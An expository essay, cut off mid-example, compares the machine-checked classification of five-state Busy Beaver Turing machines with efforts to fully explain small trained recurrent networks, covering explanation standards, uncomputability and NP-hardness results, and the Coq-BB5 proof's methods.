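# What small Turing machines suggest about fully explaining small trained networks

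## Two kinds of small program and what it means to explain one

The Busy Beaver problem, which the mathematician Tibor Radó posed in 1962, is to find how long a very small computer program can run before it stops. Mechanistic interpretability means trying to work out what algorithm a trained neural network runs from the numbers inside it. The two subjects have different researchers and methods, but in both, people have tried to understand a tiny program completely. Volunteers finished the five-state Busy Beaver case in 2024, with a machine-checked proof covering 181,385,789 programs. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, report in *AlgZoo* that they have put substantial effort into a network with 432 adjustable numbers and have failed to understand it fully. How much we can learn about trained networks from the Busy Beaver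 work depends on how similar the programs are and on what "completely" means in each case.

### Turing machines and the numbers S(n)

A Turing machine is an idealised program that works on an endless tape divided into cells. Each cell holds a symbol, here 0 or 1. A head sits over one cell, and the machine is in one of a finite number of states. At each step, the machine looks up its state and the symbol under the head in a table, which gives the symbol to write, whether to move the head one cell left or right, and the state to enter next. If the table has no entry for that pair, the machine halts.

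Five states and two symbols make ten pairs, so a five-state program is a table of ten entries. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the following one in 1989, and Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, prove that no halting five-state machine runs longer:

| State | Reading 0 | Reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1RB | 1LC |
| B | 1RC | 1RB |
| C | 1RD | 0LE |
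| D | 1LA | 1LD |
| E | (halt) | 0LA |

The entry 1RB means write 1, move right, and enter state B. In the Busy Beaver setting, every machine starts in state A on a blank tape, which contains only 0s. This machine first writes four 1s, moving right after each of the first three and left after the fourth. It then moves left over the third 1, erases the second and the first, and returns to state A seven steps after starting, on a 0 to the left of everything it has written. It continues back and forth over a growing stretch of tape until step 47,176,870, when it reads a 0 in state E for the first time.

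S(n) is the largest number of steps that any halting machine with n states and two symbols takes from a blank tape. Aaronson's *The Busy Beaver Frontier* shows the whole run of a two-state machine that reaches this maximum. It moves over four cells, fills them with 1s and halts at step six. The known values are S(1) = 1, S(2) = 6, S(3) = 21, S(4) = 107 and S(5) = 47,176,870. S(6) is unknown, but Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* explains that its known lower bounds have more digits than the universe has atoms.

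To determine S(n), researchers have to find when each n-state machine halts or prove that it never does. They do much of this work with deciders, programs that take a machine and return HALT, NONHALT or UNKNOWN. A machine that no method has settled is called a holdout, and *At the Limits of Computability* (2026) lists the six-state machines among the classes that still have holdouts.

### Small trained networks

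A neural network turns numbers into other numbers. Each of its neurons multiplies its inputs by stored numbers (the weights, or parameters), adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. In the networks discussed here, that function is usually ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. In a feedforward network, the numbers pass once through a fixed stack of layers. A recurrent network, or RNN, applies the same weights at every step of an input sequence and carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from one step to the next.

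ARC's best-studied networks are RNNs with a plain task: given a sequence of numbers, find the position of the second-largest. With x(t) for the number that arrives at step t and h(t) for the hidden state, which starts at zero, the network computes

h(t+1) = ReLU( W_hh · h(t) + W_hi · x(t) )

and, after the last number, outputs = W_oh · h. There is one output per position, and the largest output is the network's answer. The three W's are tables of weights. With 16 hidden neurons and sequences of ten numbers they hold 256, 16 and 160 weights, which makes 432.

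A version with two hidden neurons, for sequences of two numbers, is small enough to run by hand. ARC give weights that are right on every input. W_hi is (1, −1), W_hh has the rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and W_oh has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If the input is 3 and then 1, the hidden state after the first number is (3, 0), because ReLU turns the −3 into 0. After the second number it is ReLU of (−3 + 1, 3 − 1), which is (0, 2). The outputs are −2 and 2, so the network picks the second position, where the smaller number is.

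Nobody chooses a trained network's weights the way people chose those ten. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, a score of how badly the network does on examples. We can think of this as selecting one setting of the weights that performs well from an enormous number of possible settings. Nothing in the procedure favours a setting that a person could follow.

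### Three meanings of "fully explained"

To *settle a property* of a program is to answer one yes-or-no question about it with certainty. For Turing machines, the question is whether the machine halts from a blank tape. Settling it may require little insight. Anyone with a laptop can confirm that the champion halts by running it for all 47 million steps, without understanding why it takes that many.

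One can also *estimate a quantity*, or prove a bound on it. For networks the quantity is usually accuracy, the share of inputs on which the answer is right. People ordinarily estimate it by running the network on random inputs and counting the right answers. ARC instead want a mechanistic estimate, meaning one deduced from the network's structure. Bad mechanistic estimates are easy to make. If a network has to choose among ten positions, one can say 10% without looking at its weights. ARC therefore grade an estimate in two ways. They compare its error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computing, and they use surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much of the network's good performance an explanation leaves unexplained or merely assumes. By ARC's standard, a network is fully understood when that total is no greater than the number of bits of selection that training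 put into it.

The third possibility, and probably what most people have in mind, is to *describe the mechanism*, which means giving a complete account of what the program does and why that produces its behaviour. This is the hardest of the three to define. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) asks for explanations that trace causes inside the model and that evidence could refute. It also identifies a conjecture that the field relies on without stating, that humans can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise. But a ten-entry table is already an exact causal account of its Turing machine, as a list of weights is of its network, and neither satisfies anyone as an explanation. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) addresses this by also requiring succinctness. It defines an algorithm as something considerably shorter and more abstract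 than the program, and a network that has one is explainable in a strong sense. It also proves that most programs have no such algorithm.

That theorem is less discouraging than it sounds, because the "most programs" it describes are arbitrary ones. Training selected the network for doing a task well, and the search for champions selected the Marxen–Buntrock machine for running long and then stopping. We can't learn from a count of all programs whether programs selected in these ways tend to have short descriptions.

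In practice, researchers can have one of the three kinds of explanation and still lack another. Blanchard and colleagues can restate the behaviour of Antihydra, a six-state machine, as a short rule for repeatedly transforming a whole number. This describes its mechanism well, but they could not say whether it halts. ARC can say roughly what several neurons of the 432-parameter network compute, but has not been able to turn that into an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy.

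### Length in bits

Specifying a five-state machine takes about 44 bits. Each entry in its table is either empty or one of 2 × 2 × 5 = 20 instructions (a symbol, a direction and a state). With 21 choices in each of ten places, there are 21^10 possible tables, or about 16.7 trillion. A six-state table has 25 choices in each of twelve places, so specifying one takes about 56 bits. ARC's networks store real numbers, and at the usual 32 bits per weight they take many more bits to specify.

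| Program | Entries or weights | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Five-state Turing machine | 10 | 44 |
| Six-state Turing machine | 12 | 56 |
| Smallest second-largest-number RNN | 10 | 320 |
| 32-parameter RNN | 32 | 1,024 |
| 432-parameter RNN | 432 | 13,824 |

The 432-parameter network is over 300 times as long as the five-state champion, and even the smallest network in ARC's collection, with eight parameters, needs 256 bits. On its face, this difference in length explains much of why one project finished and the other has not. The comparison is simple arithmetic on counts from ARC and from Blanchard and colleagues, though neither group makes it.

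Both columns are overestimates, though. Many five-state tables differ only in the names of their states, or in entries the machine never reaches. Removing these duplicates leaves 181,385,789 machines, few enough to number with 28 bits. Nobody could have known that figure in advance, since the proof and the list had to be built together. The overestimate is probably far greater for networks, because one can rescale a neuron's inputs and outputs without changing what the network does, and the last digits of most weights hardly matter. ARC therefore treat the bits in the weights only as an upper bound on how much selection training can have done.

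Length is also a poor guide to difficulty. A six-state machine takes only 12 more bits to describe than a five-state one, but there are six-state machines that no one has been able to figure out. A 13,824-bit network could in principle be easier to explain than a 56-bit Turing machine, if the questions people ask about it are easier.

### Where the two kinds of program differ

The two kinds of program raise different questions, and they differ most in running time. A Turing machine can run for any number of steps. The 432-parameter network always halts, because it applies its recurrent weights ten times, once for each number in the sequence, and then gives its answer. The Busy Beaver problem is hard almost entirely because it sets no time limit. Anyone can find out what a machine does in its first million steps by running it that long.

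The network is hard to explain because it has infinitely many possible inputs. A Busy Beaver machine has only one, the blank tape, and if the machine halts, a single run shows everything it does. ARC's networks must handle any sequence of real numbers, so no one can test every input. ARC measures their accuracy over sequences drawn from a normal distribution. For the ten-parameter network, it is feasible to divide the possible inputs into regions and check them one at a time, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. A method built to analyze an endless run on one input therefore won't necessarily work for short runs on infinitely many inputs.

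Turing machine tables are discrete, while network weights vary continuously. Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge (2021) observe in *Geometry of Program Synthesis* that discreteness leaves no interesting "space" of programs to move about in. Changing one entry produces another machine, which may behave in a wholly different way. Training a network depends on the fact that a small change in a weight normally makes a small change in the loss. Continuity also helps somewhat in explaining a network, since one can treat a weight of 0.98 as a 1 and see how well that accounts for its behaviour. But the small errors add up, a problem Turing machines do not have, and ARC say that they have not dealt with these errors in the 432-parameter case.

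The two also differ in how exact an explanation must be. A Turing machine either halts or doesn't, and even if its chance of halting looks negligible, it remains a holdout until someone proves which. Nobody demands that much exactness for a network. The 432-parameter network is right 95.3% of the time, and an explanation that put its accuracy at 95% would be very good.

Finally, the two kinds of researcher get their programs in different ways. The five-state result required settling every machine on the list, so a single unsolved machine could have blocked it. Someone explaining a network has to deal only with that network. But most machines on an exhaustive list are dull, and a network trained to do its task well is not a random draw, so it is fairer to compare it with the champions and the last machines to be settled. Aaronson defends the Busy Beaver game on similar grounds, arguing that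 it optimises hard for a goal no ordinary programmer has and so turns up programs no programmer would write. Blanchard and colleagues call the strangest of these programs "algorithms in the wild".

### The closest match, and who has drawn the comparison

An RNN that runs for a long time is the common kind of network most like a Turing machine, because both repeatedly apply one fixed set of rules to a changing store of information. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (Bates, 2026) provides software that takes a Turing machine's table and, without training, computes the weights of a network that simulates the machine exactly. The recurrent version follows a construction that Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag published in the 1990s. It keeps the tape as two stacks of symbols and stores each stack as a single fraction. An empty stack is 0, and pushing symbol a onto a stack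 with value v gives (v + 2a + 1)/4. For example, pushing a 1 onto an empty stack gives 3/4, and then pushing a 0 gives 7/16.

Real RNNs resemble Turing machines only for a while, because their precision is finite and each further symbol on the stack needs more digits. In a compact one-layer variant with 64-bit numbers, Bates finds that about nine symbols come off the stack reliably before rounding errors take over. By comparison, a five-state Turing machine can leave 4,098 1s on its tape. Finite precision also means that a hidden state has only finitely many possible values, so a network running without new input must eventually repeat itself, and whether it halts is decidable in principle.

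Bates also warns that trained networks lack the clarity of these constructed ones, where every weight has a known job, because trained neurons may be reordered, rescaled and entangled. Reordering seems the least serious of these problems. Sixteen hidden neurons can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways, more than the number of five-state tables, but an explanation of one order works for all of them, just as renaming a Turing machine's states doesn't change what it does. Entanglement, where one neuron takes part in several jobs, is much more likely to be the real obstacle.

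A few authors have connected the two subjects directly. The most explicit connection is in *Interpretability for Turing Machines*, where Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026) apply a technique developed for neural networks to programs whose workings they already know. They first replace each fixed instruction in the Turing machine with a set of probabilities, so that the machine sits in a continuous space with a loss, as a network does. Then they make one input at a time slightly more common and record how the loss around each table entry responds. The responses form a grid with a row for every input and a column for every entry.

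Their test cases were 38,019 simple machines that read a string from left to right and accept it if it contains an A or a 0. All of them give the right answers on the test strings, but in different ways. Some keep accepted and rejected strings in separate states throughout, and some treat letters and digits alike. Snikkers and colleagues prove that both features must produce patterns in the grid, and they find these patterns in their measurements. In five example machines, the measured departure from symmetry was at most 0.04 where the machine had the symmetry being tested, and at least 0.19 where it did not. This is fairly good evidence that the technique detects internal structure as well as behaviour. But the machines ran for only five steps on strings of at most three symbols, with a probability attached to each string. This setup makes the Turing machines more like networks, but it also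 removes the question of whether they halt.

The theory behind it comes from Murfet and Troiani's *Programs as Singularities* (2025), which shows that two programs can compute the same function while the loss has a different shape around each, so a learning process may favour one over the other. Stephen Wolfram's *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* studies stripped-down models of learning and ties their success to computational irreducibility, which means that for some simple programs there is no quicker way to learn the outcome than to run them. If he is right, requiring trained systems to be understandable would cut them off from the power of irreducible computation, as *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) summarises his argument.

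None of this work is about the Busy Beaver classification. Blanchard and colleagues discuss AI as a possible prover and collaborator, not as something to be explained, and ARC's account of its networks does not mention Turing machines. No published study appears to compare the five-state result with the attempts to explain small trained networks, so any lesson drawn from one for the other is an inference and has to hold despite their differences in time, inputs and exactness.

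## What proofs of impossibility and hardness say about short programs

Some questions about programs have no general method of solution, and others have methods that can take far too long. Mathematicians have proved theorems of both types about Turing machines and neural networks. These theorems all have conditions, and some of the conditions fail for a five-state machine or a network with 432 parameters, so the theorems may not be the reason small programs are hard to explain.

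### Why no program computes S

Aaronson gives a short argument that no program can compute S(n) for every n. If such a program existed, we could build a Turing machine that writes the number n on its tape, runs the program to get S(n), and idles for more than S(n) steps before it halts. Writing n takes a number of states roughly proportional to the number of digits in n, and everything else takes a fixed number of states. For a large enough n, the whole machine therefore has fewer than n states, yet it halts after more than S(n) steps. This is a contradiction, because S(n) is the most steps that any machine with n or fewer states can take before halting, so no such program exists.

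The same argument works for any computable function in place of S, so S eventually outgrows every computable function. It therefore has no computable upper bound.

The theorem rules out a single method that computes S(n) for all n, so each new value may need new ideas, but it doesn't make any particular value unknowable. For example, a program that prints 47,176,870 computes S(5). Once we know S(5), we can check whether any of the 16.7 trillion five-state tables halts by running it for 47,176,870 steps. As Aaronson points out, the champion's table would be just as useful, since we could run it and count the steps to get S(5). That table takes only 44 bits to specify, but nobody could be sure it was the right one without settling the other machines first.

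### Open problems as short programs

Some machines are hard to settle because people designed them that way. Goldbach's conjecture, open since 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A program can go through the even numbers from 4 up, try all pairs of smaller primes for each one, and halt if no pair adds up to it. It halts only if the conjecture is false. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 25-state Turing machine that does this, and a verification of it in the proof assistant Lean, which checks every step of a formal proof. Proving the value of S(25) requires determining whether this machine halts, and therefore settling Goldbach's conjecture.

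The same recipe works for any statement of the form "every whole number has property P", as long as a computer can check P for any one number in finite time. If there is a counterexample, the machine eventually reaches it and halts.

*On the hardness of knowing busy beaver values BB(15) and BB(5, 4)* (Stérin and Woods, 2021) applies the recipe to a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1979. Erdős conjectured that 1, 4 and 256 are the only powers of 2 with no digit 2 in base 3, where they are written 1, 11 and 100111. Stérin and Woods first built a machine with five states and four symbols, which starts in state C and uses # as the blank.

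| State | Job | Reading 0 | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading # |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Double | 0RD | 2RD | 1RC | #LT |
| C | Double and add the carried 1 | 1RD | 0RC | 2RC | 1RD |
| T | Check for a 2 | 0LT | 1LT | 2LW | #LK |
| W | Return to the first digit | 0LW | 1LW | 2LW | #RD |
| K | Count the exceptions | 1RW | 2RW | (halt) | 0RW |

The tape holds a power of 2 in base 3, last digit first. States D and C double it much as one would on paper. Twice 2 is 4, which is 11 in base 3, so the machine writes 1 and enters C to carry the other 1. Doubling 64, or 2101 in base 3, gives 11202, or 128. The head then moves back over the result in state T. If it finds a 2, the machine returns to the first digit and doubles again. If not, state K raises a counter, which goes from blank to 0, then 1, then 2 as the machine passes 1, 4 and 256. The machine would halt if it reached a fourth power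 of 2 with no 2 among its base-3 digits. Stérin and Woods then simulate this machine with one that has 15 states and the usual two symbols, and prove both correct.

The four-symbol table takes about 107 bits to specify, and we know what every entry is for because someone designed it. Still, nobody has proved that the machine runs forever, and the same is true of Antihydra, which no one designed.

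The evidence that the Erdős machine never halts is very strong. Saye verified the conjecture for every exponent up to about 5.9 × 10^21 in *On Two Conjectures Concerning the Ternary Digits of Powers of Two*. A rough probability argument also suggests that a later exception is very unlikely. In base 3, 2^n has about 0.63n digits. If each were equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, the chance that none was a 2 would be (2/3)^(0.63n), which is already about 1 in 10^111 at n = 1,000. But the digits are not random, and Google DeepMind's *Digit 2 in base 3 representation of 2^n*, an entry in a collection of formally stated problems, still lists the statement as a conjecture.

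The recipe doesn't fit some famous problems, such as the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. It would be false if the sequence from some starting number grew without limit, but Stérin and Woods note that there is no known way for a program to recognise this, so we don't know how to write one that halts on every counterexample. They found a 124-state machine for the weaker claim that no number returns to itself except in the known cycle, though they had not yet proved that the machine works as intended.

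### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis settled

Aaronson, with Yuri Matiyasevich and Stefan O'Rear, described a 744-state machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. The hypothesis is about the zeros of a function closely tied to the distribution of primes. It was open until 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checkers had accepted it, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). That statement doesn't mention the 744-state machine, but the proof implies that the machine never halts, provided its table is right. Stérin and Woods remarked in 2021 that nobody had published a proof that the table is right.

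We can now say whether this machine halts, but we have little insight into why. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) points out that the checks establish that the code proves the statement but do not explain the proof. Alpöge released no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

The result also doesn't bring us close to finding S(744). The 744-state machines include the Goldbach machine with 719 unused states added, and Goldbach's conjecture is still open. In September 2026, the Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had proved a weaker version, in which the two numbers need not be prime and each need only have an odd number of prime factors, as 8 and 12 do. On 4 December, Karazoupis (2026) still treated the original as a conjecture in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics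 in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, and used it to show how a formal statement can go wrong. In his deliberately faulty Lean version, 3 and 3 count as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards, and all six checkers accept the proof. Turning a conjecture into a Turing machine requires the same care.

The Collatz conjecture is also open. ProofAtlas, a site for AI-assisted mathematics, has a Lean-checked proof that a positive fraction of starting numbers reach 1 quickly, but describes the full conjecture as unsolved. In a post of 1 December, theHigherGeometer (2026) suggests it may be the hardest open conjecture that is simple to explain.

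### Where the axioms run out

Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, is a standard set of axioms for mathematics. O'Rear built a 748-state machine that enumerates every proof from these axioms and halts if it reaches a contradiction, such as a proof of 0 = 1. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. So if ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZF can't prove that it does. ZF can't prove the value of S(748) either. If it could, it could also prove that the machine was still running after S(748) steps and so would never halt.

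Aaronson extends this to any set of axioms that a computer can list and that proves only true statements of arithmetic. Each such set settles only finitely many values of S. A larger set of this kind may settle more values, but still only finitely many.

Nobody knows where the limit is for ZF. The first explicit machine, which Adam Yedidia and Aaronson built in 2016, had 7,910 states. O'Rear's has 748, and others have since reached 636 and then 432, though Blanchard and colleagues describe these last two as pending verification. Yedidia and Aaronson's machine relied on combinatorial statements devised by Harvey Friedman, whereas O'Rear's searches directly for a contradiction in ZF. Both save many states by writing a program on the tape and then interpreting it. Aaronson conjectures that ZF cannot prove the value of S(20), and that Peano arithmetic, a weaker set of axioms for whole numbers,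 cannot prove the value of S(10). He based these guesses partly on how fast the state counts had been falling.

ZF cannot prove that O'Rear's machine never halts, but anyone who trusts ZF already believes that it never halts, and stronger axioms prove it.

The table gives the length of each machine in bits, counted in the same way as the 44 bits for a five-state machine.

| Machine halts only if this is false | States | Bits | Status in December 2026 |
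|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's conjecture on powers of 2 | 15 | 178 | Open |
| Goldbach's conjecture | 25 | 333 | Open |
| Consistency of ZF | 432 (pending verification) | 9,293 | Not provable in ZF, if ZF is consistent |
| Riemann hypothesis | 744 | 17,171 | Proved |
| Consistency of ZF | 748 | 17,275 | Not provable in ZF, if ZF is consistent |

The Goldbach machine is about as long as ARC's ten-parameter network, and the Riemann machine is about a quarter longer than the 432-parameter one. The ten-parameter network stops after two steps, but mathematicians have been unable to settle Goldbach's conjecture for almost three centuries.

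### Exact questions about feedforward networks

An algorithm can always answer exact questions about a feedforward network, such as whether any input in a given range produces a wrong answer. A ReLU neuron is either on and passes its input along, or off and outputs 0. Once we fix which neurons are on, the network reduces to a linear formula. Linear programming, a fast standard technique, can then determine whether any input in the range produces that pattern and a wrong answer. A network with N neurons has at most 2^N patterns, so the procedure always finishes.

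It may not finish soon, though. ARC's 432-parameter network has 16 neurons and runs for ten steps, which makes it equivalent to a feedforward network with 160 neurons. That allows at most 2^160 patterns, or about 10^48, most of which can't occur. At the first step, for example, all 16 neurons depend on the sign of a single number, so only two of the 65,536 patterns for that step are possible. But there is no guarantee that the number left is manageable.

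In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues (2017) proved that the difficulty is general. They showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear limits and whose output also meets given linear limits. NP is the class of problems for which one can check a proposed solution quickly, in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. P is the class of problems that one can solve quickly. Almost all computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

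The proof encodes a logic puzzle called 3-SAT as a network. The puzzle is to make every clause in a list true, where each clause is something like "a, or not b, or c". Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and for this clause let t = a + (1 − b) + c. If the clause is false, t is 0, and otherwise it is at least 1. So 1 − ReLU(1 − t) is 0 for a false clause and 1 for a true one. A final neuron adds up these values, and its output equals the number of clauses only if all of them are true. To rule out inputs like 0.5, we can add an output ReLU(1 − 2a) + ReLU(2a − 1) for each input a and require it to equal 1. For inputs from 0 to 1, this happens only at 0 and 1. Anyone who can tell whether the network ever produces all the required outputs can therefore tell whether the puzzle has a solution.

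In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange repaired some flaws in the original proof. They also showed that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer, so the difficulty doesn't come from depth.

The theorem is about ReLU networks of every size, just as the uncomputability of S is about all n. It sets no lower limit on the time needed for any one network. Katz and colleagues published it alongside a practical verifier, which they used on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU neurons each.

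### The cost of finding circuits

Interpretability researchers often look for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces some behaviour when everything else is switched off. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham, in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), studied many versions of this task for simple feedforward networks. Finding the smallest circuit that gives the network's answer on one particular input is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP, though one can check a candidate by running it. If the circuit has to match the network on every input, even checking a candidate is a hard problem of the type that Katz and colleagues studied. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham also prove that accepting approximate answers often doesn't help.

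Some weaker versions of the problem are easy. For example, to find a circuit that works and contains at least one neuron it can't do without, we can delete neurons one at a time, in any order, until the answer changes, and then put the last one back. The resulting circuit may be much larger than the smallest one.

ARC's networks are small enough that the hardness of choosing among subsets of neurons doesn't matter. Sixteen neurons have 65,536 subsets, and a laptop can try them all. If researchers can't explain the 432-parameter network, the number of candidate circuits of this kind is not the reason. These hardness results matter much more for large networks, where exhaustive search is infeasible.

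### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until recently, many researchers assumed that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. This assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is stronger than P ≠ NP. In October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted it with a machine-checked proof, which Lance Fortnow discusses in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The new algorithms take less than exponential time, but their running time may still grow faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, so P versus NP remains open.

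The NP-completeness result of Katz and colleagues and the NP-hardness results for circuits do not depend on the hypothesis. They still matter only if P ≠ NP. But we can no longer argue that verifying the worst networks must take exponential time because 3-SAT does. The new algorithms do not give us a fast verifier. To use them on a network, we would first have to translate it into 3-SAT, and the translation could add enough variables to cancel the speedup.

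Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham also show that some searches stay hard even when the circuit is small, assuming FPT ≠ W[1], a conjecture from parameterized complexity. Roughly, the conjecture is that no algorithm can find k points that are all joined to one another in a diagram of n points with a running time that grows explosively only in k. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implied this conjecture and was one of the main reasons for believing it. The hypothesis has failed, but that is not known to make the conjecture false. Results that depend on the conjecture are now less secure than those that need only P ≠ NP.

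The uncomputability of S needs no unproved assumption of this kind, so it stands whatever happens to P versus NP.

### Recurrent networks with unlimited time

Some questions about a network become undecidable again if it can run with no time limit. Siegelmann and Sontag, whose construction Bates follows, proved in *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets* (1995) that recurrent networks can simulate every Turing machine. A network of 886 neurons can simulate a universal Turing machine, which runs any other Turing machine from a description of it.

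Their networks can do this because they can read and remove symbols from a stack stored as a fraction. In the encoding that Bates uses, a stack with 0 on top has a value below 1/2, and a stack with 1 on top has a value of at least 3/4. To read the top symbol, the network computes 4v − 2, where v is the stack's value, and replaces anything below 0 by 0 and anything above 1 by 1. Two ReLU neurons can make these replacements. To remove a top symbol a, the network computes 4v − 2a − 1. For the stack 7/16, the first formula gives −1/4, so the symbol is 0, and the second gives 3/4, which is the stack before that 0 was added. Because of the gap between 1/2 and 3/4, a continuous function can read the top symbol exactly.

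It follows that no program can decide, for every such network, whether a chosen neuron will ever switch on. One could also convert the 25-state Goldbach machine into a recurrent network. Determining whether its "halt" neuron ever switches on would then settle Goldbach's conjecture.

Siegelmann and Sontag's theorem assumes that the weights are exact fractions, the hidden state can have as many digits as the computation needs, and the number of steps is unlimited. ARC's networks stop after a set number of steps, so the method of going through the on-off patterns applies to them, and the theorem gives no reason to think any question about them is undecidable. The theorem is more relevant to a network that keeps feeding its own output back in, but only if the network is idealised to have unlimited precision.

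### From the worst case to a trained network

All of the hard networks in these proofs are built by hand to contain something hard, such as a 3-SAT instance in one proof and a Turing machine's transition table in another. None of the theorems gives the probability that training would produce such a network, so they don't establish how hard a typical trained network is to explain.

There are arguments both ways about the typical case. A network that learns to find the second-largest of ten numbers has no obvious reason to acquire a hidden logic puzzle. This gives some reason for optimism about ARC's networks, but it is far from a proof, since training might reach the right answers by a needlessly messy route. But suppose someone trains a network to recognise solutions to one very large 3-SAT puzzle, and it learns to do so perfectly. Asking whether the network ever answers yes is then the same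 as asking whether the puzzle has a solution. This difficulty comes from the task, so no choice of training method would remove it.

The theorems are mostly about exact answers. Finding out whether a network is ever wrong may require searching an enormous number of inputs for a single bad one. Estimating how often it is wrong is much easier. For a network that is right about 95% of the time, testing 10,000 random inputs gives its accuracy with a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points. None of the results here shows that ARC's mechanistic estimates can't do as well as random sampling.

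The leading experts on the Busy Beaver problem also underestimated how many states a machine could have before the problem became impossible to solve. In 1963, Radó wrote that the four-state case seemed "entirely hopeless at present". Twenty years later, Allen Brady published a proof that S(4) = 107. In 1990, Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove the value of S(5).

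## The machine-checked classification of all five-state machines

Brady's prediction about S(5) stood for 34 years, until a volunteer who uses the name mxdys released a proof in the spring of 2024 that S(5) = 47,176,870. *Coq-BB5* is written in the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq) and builds on two years of work by an online project, the Busy Beaver Challenge. The proof lists the five-state machines and shows, for each one, either that it halts within 47,176,870 steps or that it never halts. The Marxen–Buntrock champion takes exactly that many steps, so this upper bound is the value of S(5).

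### Filling in the table only when a run needs it

The listing method, tree normal form, comes from Brady's doctoral thesis in the 1960s. It starts with a machine whose table is empty. This machine halts at once because it has no entry for state A reading 0. The list then branches into a new machine for each useful way of filling that entry.

There are only four useful choices for the machine's first instruction: 0RA, 1RA, 0RB and 1RB. The next state can be A or B, but C, D and E would just be other names for B, because the machine has not yet visited any of these four states. Machines that begin by moving left are mirror images of machines that begin by moving right, so the list can leave them out.

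A machine that starts with 0RA moves right over blank cells forever in state A and never uses its other nine entries, so one verdict covers 21^9 tables, or about 794 billion. The same is true of 1RA. With 0RB or 1RB, the machine next reads a 0 in state B, finds no entry and halts, so the list branches again. This time there are 12 ways to fill in the missing entry, since the next state can be A, B or C.

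The procedure then repeats. If a machine halts at a missing entry, the list branches. If it never halts, the branch ends, because the run will never reach the remaining missing entries. On the branch that leads to the champion, the run first uses the entries in the order A0, B0, C0, D0, A1, C1, E1, D1, B1, where A0 means state A reading 0. It has used all nine by step 17, but does not reach the tenth, E0, for another 47 million steps.

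The saving grows by roughly a factor of ten with each extra state, as counts from Blanchard and colleagues show:

| States | Possible tables | Machines on the list | Tables per listed machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,561 | 61 | 107 |
| 3 | 4,826,809 | 5,417 | 891 |
| 4 | 6,975,757,441 | 858,909 | 8,121 |
| 5 | 16,679,880,978,201 | 181,385,789 | 91,958 |

The list omits machines with all ten entries filled, which have no way to halt.

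Marxen and Buntrock used a tree of this kind to find their champion in 1989. They stopped following a machine after a certain number of steps, and their search took about ten days. A similar search for the Busy Beaver Challenge in 2022, with a limit of 47,176,870 steps, left 88,664,064 machines still running. Finding long-running machines this way is fairly easy, but it was hard to prove that none of those 88 million would ever stop.

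### How many machines each method settled

The proof passes each machine through a series of methods, most of them deciders, until one settles it. The table groups the results by method, in roughly the order the proof applies them.

| Method | Never halt | Halt | Machines left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loops | 126,994,099 | 48,379,711 | 6,011,979 |
| n-gram closed sets | 6,005,142 | 0 | 6,837 |
| Repeated word lists | 6,577 | 0 | 260 |
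| Finite automata | 23 | 0 | 237 |
| Weighted automata | 17 | 0 | 220 |
| Long simulation | 0 | 183 | 37 |
| Individual proofs | 13 | 0 | 24 |
| Reduction to machines already solved | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 133,005,895 | 48,379,894 | |

The loop decider, which also identifies machines that halt early, settled 175,373,810 machines, or about 96.7% of the list. The n-gram method settled about 99.9% of the rest. The remaining entries in the table cover the last 6,837 machines, about one in 26,500 of the full list.

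Most of the machines are very easy to classify. Within 130 steps, 48,367,435 of them halt and another 126,950,828 have visibly entered a loop. The proof runs the loop decider with this short limit first, then the quicker n-gram tests, and later the loop decider again with a limit of 4,100 steps. Only two machines need a longer loop search, with a limit of 1,050,000 steps.

### Recognising a loop

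If a machine returns to exactly the same state, head position and tape, it will loop forever. In another kind of loop, the machine repeats the same moves a little further along the tape each time. Shen Lin, who worked out S(3) with Radó, described these travelling loops in 1963. They make up about 86% of the loops the decider found.

The following machine is an example:

| State | Reading 0 | Reading 1 |
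|---|---|---|
| A | 1RB | (halt) |
| B | 1LB | 1LC |
| C | 0RD | 0RC |
| D | 1LE | 1RE |
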